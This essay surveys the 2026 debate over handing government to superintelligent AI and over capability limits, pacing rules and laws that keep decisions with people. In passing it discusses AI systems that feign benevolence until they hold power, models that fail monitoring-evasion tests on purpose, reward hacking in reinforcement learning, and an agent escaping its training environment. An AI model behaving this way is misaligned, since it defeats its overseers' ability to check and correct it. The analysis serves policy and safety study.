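Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander still supports campaigning for a global pause in AI development, so Alexander isn't asking for a handover as soon as possible. His preferred plan, which he describes in *Introducing Plan A*, depends on the United States and China regulating AI jointly.

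### Five forms of AI government

Parekh lists five visions of handover from Alexander's essay. Each name refers to a familiar political idea, and the table's entries on what authority people would keep are inferences from those ideas. A real constitution could divide the powers differently.

| Version | Idea behind the name | What people would keep | What they would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | Turkey's army, which saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic and overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980 | Elections and everyday government | The last word on the constitution |
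| President Claude | A president, with Anthropic's AI model in the office | The legislature, the courts and perhaps the next election | Running the government and commanding the army |
| Parliament of Angels | An assembly whose members are benevolent AI systems | Perhaps the choice of members | Making the laws |
| Night Watchman | A state that only prevents violence, theft and fraud | Most choices about how to live and what rules to live by | The use of force |
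| God | An all-powerful and perfectly good ruler | Whatever the AI thinks they should have | The final say on everything |

How much an AI government decides is separate from whether people can dismiss it. President Claude might decide a great deal and still lose an election. A Night Watchman would decide much less, but people probably couldn't dismiss it, because an AI that a large army could switch off couldn't stop large armies from fighting.

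Teslo thinks Alexander favours the last version, God. Alexander's condition is that people build a godlike AI and determine "to our own satisfaction" that it is fully aligned. They could then ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo found few concrete accounts of how a handover would work. The most detailed, in Teslo's view, is *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent members of the AI safety community.

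### Whether anyone could verify benevolence

Teslo doubts that people could ever establish that an AI was benevolent. An AI that wanted power would have good reason to behave well until it succeeded, so good behaviour before then proves little.

Suppose half of the AI systems that might govern are benevolent and half are impostors, and a test passes every benevolent system and catches 90% of the impostors. One of every 11 systems that pass would be an impostor. To reduce that to one in a thousand, the test would have to catch 99.9% of them. Nobody could measure the test's success rate without a supply of impostors as clever as the real candidates. Researchers can train deceptive systems and see whether a test exposes them, but they would learn only about the kinds of deception they knew how to create.

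Zhou thinks perfect alignment is impossible. He sees every mind, human or artificial, as a coalition of competing wills, so nobody has a single set of wishes that an AI could fully carry out. He may well be right, but an imperfect ruler could still be better than the alternatives. His objection is strongest against the God version, in which nobody could correct any remaining misalignment.

Voters choose presidents on far weaker evidence, such as speeches and a few debates, as Alexander could point out. But choosing the wrong president is less dangerous, because presidents serve limited terms and depend on officials and soldiers who may refuse an order. Even dictators die, as Stalin did in 1953. An AI government would have none of these limits unless its designers put them in, and a superintelligent one might find a way around them.

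Alexander's argument depends on verification being possible, so someone who thinks it is impossible can accept the whole argument and still oppose every handover. But in practice, a company that regards a handover as an acceptable ending has less reason to preserve people's ability to govern without AI.

### Who would have to agree

Teslo asks where the plan provides for the consent of most of humanity. Zhou answers for himself, "I do not consent". The "our" in Alexander's phrase "our own satisfaction" could mean all of humanity or one company's safety team.

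A related dispute makes the second possibility seem less far-fetched. In October 2026, Alexander argued against urging worried employees of AI companies to make quitting their main response to the danger. He wanted to leave room for a "plan C", in which the more responsible companies build very powerful AI as far ahead of their rivals as they can, then use the lead to make it safer. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that nationalists recommend the same plan for their own country, with the good guys racing to build a dangerous technology before the bad guys do. He thinks AI intellectuals in the San Francisco area have moved from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking.

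Plan C would leave the strongest AI with a few companies, though it would not itself hand control to AI. The companies' staff would be best placed to judge whether the AI was good enough to govern, and they might feel they had no time to ask anyone else.

A worldwide referendum would be fairer, but if 60% of the world's people agreed to the handover, more than three billion would not have. People can bear losing an ordinary election partly because they can win the next one. A permanent handover would take away that chance, including from people who had voted for the AI and later changed their minds. It would also bind everyone born afterwards, and Thomas Paine argued in *Rights of Man* (1791) that no generation has the right to bind later ones.

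Failing to ask people about other things doesn't make it acceptable to hand control to AI without asking them. Alexander could point out that hardly anyone consented to their present government, as David Hume observed in 1748, and that AI companies didn't ask the public before trying to build superintelligence. Both points are true, but they are reasons to ask people about superintelligence as well.

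### Whether people could take power back

Denmark deliberately handed power to its king in October 1660. After a ruinous war with Sweden, an assembly in Copenhagen made the crown hereditary and left King Frederick III to write a new constitution. The nobles agreed only after he had closed the city gates. Frederick gave himself absolute power, which his successors kept for 188 years, until Frederick VII gave it up in 1848 amid demonstrations at home and revolutions abroad. Like any king, Frederick VII needed officials and soldiers, and they might have sided with the demonstrators. An AI government with automated police would not depend on people who could turn against it.

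People could give the AI a fixed term and vote at the end on whether to renew it. The Roman Republic limited its dictators to six months, and for centuries they stepped down on time. The limit failed when Sulla, and later Julius Caesar, had armies that would support them as dictators with no time limit. A fixed term therefore protects people only if the ruler cannot stay in office by force.

A simple calculation shows how much the ability to reverse a handover is worth. Suppose a bad AI government would do ten times as much harm as a good one would do good, compared with government by people. If p is the chance that the AI is benevolent, a permanent handover does more good than harm on average only if

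p > 10(1 − p)

which means that p has to be above 10/11, or about 91%. The test that caught 90% of impostors gives exactly 10/11, so even that impressive test would only make a permanent handover break even. If people could undo nine out of ten bad handovers before they did serious harm, the expected loss would fall by 90% and any p above 50% would be enough.

Supporters of a handover could answer that a benevolent AI would return power to people who asked for it. It probably would, but people most need to take power back from an AI that isn't benevolent, and that AI would have no reason to return it. They would need a way to remove it without its help, which would mean keeping some force, knowledge of how to govern and infrastructure outside its control. A hostile group would need the same things to overthrow a good AI government.

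### Whether one system should rule

Zhou argues that no single force can be trusted with authority over everyone, because people want incompatible things. A permanent settlement would create permanent losers, who would be right to reject it. For example, if a religious community wants to raise its children without outside influence and the AI thinks every child should hear other views, one of them has to lose. If the community loses in a democracy, it can keep arguing, find allies and perhaps win later.

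Ruling through one system could also make opposition harder. Zhou reports that Claude Fable 5.2 can often identify him as the author of essays he has never published, and can sometimes identify him from as few as ten or twelve messages. A government with that ability could find out who wrote an anonymous pamphlet. A good government might not use the information, but its critics would have to trust it not to.

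Parekh orders the possible answers to "who decides?" from narrowest to widest: one AI, a few AI companies, one national capital, two capitals, or billions of people and AI systems. He prefers the last. Going by the fish farm example, Alexander might respond that billions of independent AI systems could compete as destructively as the farms did, and that the least scrupulous might win.

But rules can restrain competitors without one ruler controlling everything. Federal countries, for example, give the central government a few powers and leave the rest to states or provinces. A Night Watchman that enforced only a ban on conquest would address much of Alexander's worry and some of Zhou's. The fish farm argument requires much less control than God would have.

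The Parliament of Angels seems to avoid rule by one system, but having many members may make less difference than it appears. If n members make errors with a correlation of r between any two of them, their average judgement is only as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent members. With 500 members and a correlation of 0.9, that is about 1.1. A parliament of 500 near-identical copies of Claude would therefore be little better at catching its own mistakes than President Claude alone. To get real independence, people would need systems with different developers, data and aims, and such systems would be more likely to disagree about what was good for people.

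### Whether self-government matters apart from its results

Even if an AI passed every other test, people might lose something valuable by no longer governing themselves. John Stuart Mill considered almost the same case in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He rejected the common view that absolute monarchy would be the best government if a good despot could be guaranteed. Even if the despot was all-seeing, he asked, "What sort of human beings can be formed under such a regimen?" He thought people with no say in public affairs would stop thinking about them, and become less capable and less concerned for each other.

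Zhou's reasons are similar. He wants a future where people can perfect themselves, not one where something else solves all their problems. He already sees the effects of relying on AI in conference slides, emails and videos by different people that all sound like Claude.

Some evidence suggests that people value decision-making for its own sake. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz, in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), found that participants in laboratory games gave up some expected earnings to keep the right to choose. The stakes were small, though, and the choices were personal, whereas a voter in a large country is one of millions and has only a tiny chance of changing the result.

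Alexander could reply that if one person's vote hardly ever matters, an individual loses little influence in a handover and may gain a longer, healthier life. People could also go on running towns, clubs and churches, and so develop the abilities that Mill cared about. This is a good answer for the individual, but voters as a group can remove a government, and a handover could end that power.

Self-government could be valuable for its own sake and still be worth giving up in an extreme case. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but was much better than everyone dying, which he feared most. If those were the only two options, most people would probably agree with him. He thought they were the only two because he believed that nobody could now stop superintelligence and that it could only lead to one or the other.

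### Whether a handover is inevitable

Ball's "silent consensus" is a more general form of this belief. The Harvard Crimson quotes him as saying that it is a consensus "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good. He said he despised it. According to Ball, the industry reasons that AI will exceed human ability and will therefore be better suited to running companies and governments. His evidence from low unemployment is more relevant to the pace of change than to its outcome.

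An OpenAI employee who posts as roon makes a stronger case for inevitability. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, roon says it is easy to oppose a handoff in principle, but betting on advanced AI has been the best predictor of success for decades. Roon adds that organisations, whatever their original goals, end up speeding up AI and giving more of themselves to it. This resembles the supersession argument's premise that competition removes whoever keeps humans in their roles. But roon works at one of the winners, and organisations that bet on AI and failed are easier to forget.

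Mowshowitz dislikes handover as much as Ball does, but the only alternative he sees that is both better and stable is not building superintelligence. He thinks most AI companies know that a handover is unpopular, have no better solution, and hope to work one out later with the help of wiser AI.

Mowshowitz's argument supports the claim that a superintelligence will end up in control once it exists, but not the claim that people will build one. Whether they do depends on the choices of a small number of companies and governments. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine have them, although many more could have built them. Competition did not make their spread inevitable, though restraint was easier than it would be with AI, because nuclear weapons are easier to detect than AI research and earn no profit.

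Belief in inevitability can also help bring about a handover. A company that expects its rivals to build superintelligence anyway has less reason to wait. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticises technology "prophets" for presenting godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. The belief is also convenient for the people who hold it, because it implies that they are not to blame for the outcome, though many of them seem sincere. Teslo, in comments that Mowshowitz quotes, said some people in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop themselves.

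### What company leaders say they want

On 25 November 2026, the news site Axios reported that "top AI executives" were criticising the idea, which it described as widespread at Anthropic, that people should give some of their decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Mowshowitz thinks "top AI executives" largely meant OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, and calls the description uncharitable. Giving up "some" power is far from handing over control, since people already let AI make some decisions whenever they ask it to write a program.

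Dario Amodei publicly denied that he or Anthropic wanted to hand control to an AI. Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The nearest thing to an exception was a slide in a 2023 Anthropic presentation, which Zhou describes as envisioning "utopia ruled by God in a box". Mowshowitz doubts that the company had fully approved the slide.

Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. According to Parekh, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown spoke in a 2025 interview of expecting a "handoff". Parekh places Amodei under "ambiguous". One passage in Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) supports Williams's reading by suggesting that the future might include "a capitalist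 economy of AI systems", which would give resources to people according to what the systems thought worth rewarding.

Amodei offered this as one possibility among several, and said that a judgement derived from human values would guide the systems. A person can imagine such an economy without wanting AI to have the final say over it. But his denial is weak evidence, because the view is unpopular and the company had just sold shares to the public, so he would have had reason to deny the view whether or not he held it.

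The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 describes how the company wants its models to behave, and it is more informative because it guides their training. Anthropic writes that it expects to let AI do more on its own as trust grows, but that giving AI irrevocable power over important matters is a much larger step, which it wants to avoid taking now. This supports Amodei's denial for the present but leaves the long-term question open, as Williams suspects.

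Mowshowitz reports that Jan Leike, who joined Anthropic in 2024 to lead alignment research, has also disavowed the silent consensus. So Anthropic's senior staff don't all share one view.

OpenAI has taken the clearest public position against handing control to AI. *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published with the company on 30 November 2026, states that AI should "maximize human empowerment". It gives this aim as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit AI's ability relative to people's. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

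Altman has also described how people might lose control without choosing to. At a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025, he worried about a president who could do no better than follow ChatGPT's recommendations but could not fully understand them. Later that year he said it would be shameful if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive. A human board could still dismiss such an executive, so people could remain in control. But if other companies and then governments did the same, control could pass to AI through many separate appointments, even if everyone making them opposed a handover.

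Boaz Barak, Altman's colleague at OpenAI, also wants people to keep control, according to Mowshowitz, and is more open than Altman about how difficult that is. Barak hopes that aligned AI systems will stay ahead of misaligned ones. If they did, that would prevent a seizure of power, but people would then depend heavily on the aligned systems protecting them, much as they would on a Night Watchman.

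### How many people support a handover

Teslo estimates that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of the handoverist view, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside them. She based this on a few weeks of conversations in San Francisco, not a survey. According to Parekh, "some version" covers two groups, since some of the people she met welcome rule by a benevolent AI, while others are resigned to it as a way to avoid something worse. Williams cites the figure as a measure of support for handover, which may overstate how many people want it. Williams also calls the view mainstream in effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible that has considerable influence at Anthropic.

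Williams writes that handover is extremely unpopular among the general public. Surveys on related questions have found more mixed opinions. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults. It found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it.

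In 2021, IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about a proposal closer to a handover, which was to cut the number of members of parliament and give their seats to an AI with access to citizens' data. In Europe 51% of respondents were in favour, as were 75% in China, while 60% of Americans and 69% of Britons were against. Many supporters were probably expressing their opinion of politicians, and the proposal would have left some human members in parliament. The idea was also easier to like in 2021, when no AI could have done the job.

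## Limits on how capable AI may become

If people can't supervise AI that is far more capable than they are, one remedy is a capability limit, which is an agreed or legal ceiling on how capable AI systems may become, either in absolute terms or relative to people. A limit can keep people in control only if somebody can measure it, verify it and enforce it against a company or country that breaks it. People also need a safe way to lift it later, unless they mean it to be permanent.

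### What the proposals would limit

OpenAI's post of 30 November 2026, written amid the dispute over handovers, contains two principles. One is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The other is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before AI passes each new threshold. OpenAI wants limits even if alignment succeeds, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

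Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI did not propose a level for this threshold, a body to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules. Stephen Downes, a Canadian specialist in online learning, thought the proposal amounted to no limits at all.

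The phrase "relative to people" is also ambiguous. If it means people working without AI, the limit would hardly change, because unaided human ability changes very slowly. If it means people using the best AI tools, each better tool would raise the limit for the next one, so the limit would restrain AI very little.

Anthropic's proposals concern the speed of AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that developers must slow down so that work on the risks can keep up. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for American law. One would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself. It also delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks.

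The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants a much longer delay. Its *AI 2040* is a detailed scenario called "Plan A" because the group recommends it rather than predicts it. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments negotiate severe limits on AI progress and robot production, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) against building AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent but narrow, a self-driving car is autonomous but only drives, and a chatbot is general but acts only when instructed. Aguirre thinks people can keep control of tools like these, while a system with all three qualities could replace a person entirely. He would cap the computing power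 used to train and run AI, and make developers of such systems pay for any harm the systems cause, even if the developers had been careful.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes further still. It would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. The agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built anyway. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) reported that several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed the bill, but thought it unlikely to pass the then Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats have since won both houses, but President Trump could still veto it.

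### How perplexity works

OpenAI suggests perplexity as a yardstick, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads "The baker" and has to predict the rest of the sentence, "needs new ovens". As it reaches each word, it gives the correct one a probability of 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. A better model that gave each correct word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

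For n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the formula is

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Researchers usually report its logarithm, called pretraining loss, and lower is better on both scales. In the example, the loss falls from 1.39 to 0.69.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, makes the case for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict a vast amount of text, and that most other techniques make use of what it has already learned. He published OpenAI's figures, even though they help competitors see where the company stands.

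Perplexity cannot measure the gap between AI and people, though. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues tested people at predicting the next word or word fragment and found them worse than even a small version of GPT-3, a model far less capable than people at almost everything else. Perplexity is also of little use for predicting what a model will be able to do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

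### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Loss doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, models practise tasks such as mathematics and programming and receive rewards for good results. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports figures that Kaplan used for four OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

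| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. A low loss is good evidence that a model is strong, but a model with a high loss may be strong too. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had done little better in pretraining than GPT-4, which was almost three years older.

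Companies could also cheat. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains Kaplan's point that changes in training could worsen a model's loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Suppose a developer trained a model with a perplexity of 2 to give one word in every hundred a millionth of its proper probability. The model's perplexity would rise to about 2.3, but it would be just as good at everything that didn't involve those words.

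Kaplan still worries that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. A model rewarded for passing a test can learn to cheat on it. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared 19 models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. By this rough estimate, a perplexity cap would at most halve the speed of progress, with a plausible range of 35% to 75% of the present speed. Ivanov is unsure whether this would hold for the leading companies,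 especially once a cap gave them a reason to look for improvements that don't lower perplexity.

Kaplan has shown that a cap on loss alone would fail, but Pachocki had proposed using loss together with other measurements, so their positions are closer than they may appear. Kaplan would add a score for the finished model's ability, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. These would be harder to cheat as a group, but a model clever enough to evade monitoring might also fail the tests for it on purpose.

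### Legal definitions and limits on computing

The ban bill uses a definition of superintelligence rather than a score. It would cover any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that can easily be modified to do so. This is a much lower standard than outperforming the best experts at virtually everything, and a prosecutor could argue that the best models of December 2026 already meet it. The bill's other definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that ability by having a system attempt it.

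Autonomy, one of Aguirre's three criteria, is also hard to assess. A programmer can turn a chatbot into an agent by connecting it to other software and having it run repeatedly without waiting for a person. A regulator who approved the chatbot would have to keep monitoring how customers used it.

Computing is easier to count, and Aguirre suggests a ceiling of 10²⁷ operations for training one model, which was well above the total for any known model when he wrote. But Faisal reports that, according to an Anthropic co-founder, the company trained most of its 2026 models, including some of the most advanced, with fewer than 10²⁶. Aguirre's ceiling would have allowed all of these, since it is more than ten times what each of them used.

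Under a fixed limit on computing, AI ability can still rise because software improves. If better software cuts the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, then after five years a company can do with 10²⁵ operations what once took 2.4 × 10²⁷. To keep ability level, regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and they would need to know about improvements that companies treat as trade secrets.

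### Verification

The most capable AI systems are often unreleased. The lowest point on Anthropic's loss curve is a model it uses only internally, so inspectors who tested only released products would miss it. Amodei would require companies to give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and Kaplan supports something similar for checking the measurements. Such access could work well in a country whose government insisted on it. METR's redacted study of Anthropic gives some idea of what evaluators can learn from it.

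Verification between rival countries is harder, and arms control has a mixed record. Under a 1987 treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. But the 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history despite signing it.

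Large data centres are more like missile factories, because they need special chips and enormous amounts of electricity. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute relied on this in a 2025 draft treaty. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require countries to register and monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. Sixteen H100s perform about 6 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second in training, so a hidden cluster just below that size would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

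Research on better software is more like biology, since a few people can do it in an ordinary building. The draft treaty would restrict some of this research too, but inspectors could hardly tell whether researchers were still working on it. A verified agreement between the United States and China is therefore plausible for large training runs, but it would probably weaken over time as better software allowed smaller runs to produce equally capable AI.

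### Enforcement against a defector

A company can limit itself, but it loses ground to competitors by doing so. In the post Constantin reported, OpenAI said that a pause in September, after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment, came "at a real competitive cost". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead if rivals kept going.

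Fines might not be enough to keep companies within a legal limit. If a company would gain $100 billion by secretly breaking the limit, and had a one in ten chance of being caught and losing the gain, the fine would have to exceed $900 billion for cheating to lose money on average. Sanders and Casar would instead have courts dissolve offending companies and imprison individuals for up to 20 years, which is similar to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Prison might deter executives who would be willing to risk their company's money.

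The bill makes international agreements and export controls American policy, but until other governments joined, a ban would restrict only developers within reach of American law. One reason Amodei gives for not stopping AI development altogether is that authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), a member of the AI Futures Project, draws the opposite conclusion from the same short lead. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the United States cannot wait that long on its own, so it needs a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer was serious. If China still insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

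The main penalty for breaking a deal would be the other side's threat to resume development. That threat would deter a government that feared an uncontrolled race more than it wanted to win one, but not a government that thought it could win before anyone noticed. Reliable inspection matters so much because the sooner one side learned of a breach, the less the other could gain from it.

Persuading governments to negotiate at all may be the harder part. One reader of *AI 2040* objected that it assumes political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028. The reader also thought the American government might take over the AI companies, and could not find that possibility in the scenario.

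### How much time the measures would buy

Lifland's group has estimated how long Anthropic's measures would delay AI progress. A 60- to 90-day waiting period on every improvement from January 2027 would postpone AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day version would postpone them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively, if the company kept to it throughout. Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, largely because other research would continue during the delay. Lifland thinks this last figure is slightly too low, and all the estimates are very uncertain.

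A waiting period would matter more as progress became faster. Suppose each model helps build the next, and one generation takes 180 days. A wait of 60 days makes each generation a third longer. If AI later cuts the work to 30 days, the same wait makes a generation three times as long. The calculation overstates the delay, because older models can continue the research during the wait. Companies could also weaken the rule by releasing many small improvements, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last.

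Pacing of this kind could give inspectors time to examine each model before it helped design its successor, but it would not keep AI below any particular level of capability. Two to five months is also very little time to change a country's tax system or schools.

### Lifting a limit safely

A permanent limit is simpler than a conditional one because nobody has to judge whether people are ready. The ban bill takes this approach, though a later Congress could repeal it. A temporary limit requires somebody to decide whether the safeguards are good enough to lift it. OpenAI's second principle would work best if that person had no stake in the decision, since a company that has spent billions of dollars on a model has a financial reason to find its own evidence convincing.

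In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Amodei has to assume that careful management and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier. He considers even the best current practices badly inadequate. Lifland also doubts that researchers can yet judge risk well enough for rules that stop a model until its developer shows it is safe. He still supports giving governments the power to block dangerous models, because the alternative is trusting companies to weigh their own profits against everyone's safety.

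Long delays also make a limit riskier to lift. If the world's stock of AI chips grew by 50% a year during a ten-year agreement, it would be about 58 times as large at the end. If governments then lifted the limit all at once, AI could suddenly become far more capable than anything people had tested. Governments could avoid this by raising the limit in small steps and also capping the number of chips. Each step would let people observe a slightly more capable system while they could still go back, which is the strongest argument for OpenAI's idea of successive thresholds.

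A careful delay also does not settle who is in charge afterwards. Teslo's reading of *AI 2040* suggests that people could keep control for a decade and still give it up at the end. The extra years would be valuable mainly if people used them to find out whether they wanted to give up control, and to build institutions that could refuse to do so.

### Cures and wealth forgone

Each year of delay in AI development harms people whose diseases more capable AI could have cured. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. OpenAI considers it imperative to keep building smarter AI, partly to develop new treatments.

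About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to 30 million more deaths, or about 0.36% of everyone alive, and a ten-year delay would lead to ten times as many, or about 3.6%. Counting only people alive today, the ten-year delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 3.6 percentage points. Many researchers think the danger is larger than that, but how much of it a delay would remove is much less certain. Counting future generations as well would strengthen the case for delay.

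The calculation probably exaggerates the loss, because it assumes that no AI below the ceiling would help. AlphaFold is neither general nor autonomous, yet its developers shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2024. In *AI 2040*, the world economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70% a year, despite the agreed limits, and a "citizen's dividend" spreads the gains. That growth figure comes from the group's own economic model and may be wildly optimistic. But if it is even roughly right, most of the wealth people hope for does not require superintelligence, and people would mainly be giving up the discoveries that only superintelligence could make.

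### Displacement by a modest gap

People could lose their roles to AI that stayed well within any limit on its capability, since a machine need only be slightly better or cheaper than a person to take a job. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how this happened to programming at the company. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic was adding to its software. Anthropic judged this code to be about as good as human work, and expected people to stop writing code and only review it.

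A limit on how capable an AI may be also doesn't limit how many copies can run. A government might forbid any AI accountant better than the best human accountant and still allow ten million copies, each working day and night for $2 an hour. Human accountants would be able to understand and correct everything the copies did, but few of these humans would have jobs. Speed and length matter in persuasion too, since the AI that outdid elite debaters lost its advantage when researchers limited it to human levels of both.

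A limit on how capable AI may become mainly protects people's ability to understand and check what AI does. This could help greatly against a seizure of power by systems that nobody can understand, but it would do much less against gradual disempowerment.

Aguirre's limit on autonomy might protect more roles, because a capable tool without autonomy still needs somebody to set it to work. One architect with such a tool might do the work of ten, but a firm would still need an architect. Businesses would also want to escape this limit more than any other, because the reason to buy an autonomous system is to save the last architect's wages.

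## Institutions that could keep decisions with people

With a limit on AI ability, many human roles would still be at risk. People who want to keep making decisions would also need laws and organisations that reserve some decisions for them and let them take back any they hand over.

Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that AI could gradually disempower people, propose four kinds of remedy. They would measure how much influence people are losing, for example by tracking the share of major corporate decisions AI makes. They would also limit AI's influence, strengthen people's influence, and fund research on how to keep whole societies, not just individual AI systems, working for human ends. They expect the limits to be mostly stopgaps. Companies gain more from evading a limit when it costs them more money, and a country that refuses to automate may fall behind countries that have already sidelined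 their own people.

### Decisions reserved for people

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those that score borrowers or assess benefit claims, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much.

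The rule does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as credit and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, though public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that installs a credit-scoring system in early 2027 could therefore use it for years without giving anyone the powers that Article 14 describes.

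Article 14 also leaves out one of the five conditions of effective control, because it sets no minimum time for a review. It does not require anyone to count the mistakes that overseers catch, either. The article is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, such as face recognition in a crowd, and requires two people to confirm each match separately. But national law can waive this requirement for the police and border guards, who are among the most likely users.

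EU data protection law comes closer to reserving decisions for people. With some exceptions, it gives people the right not to be subject to important decisions that a machine makes alone. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A bank therefore cannot avoid the law just by having a clerk sign the decision, although somebody still has to show how much the clerk relied on the score.

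In China, the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) forbid AI to decide any case in place of a judge, however far the technology advances. The court's president, Zhang Jun, repeated in March 2026 that AI must only assist and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026).

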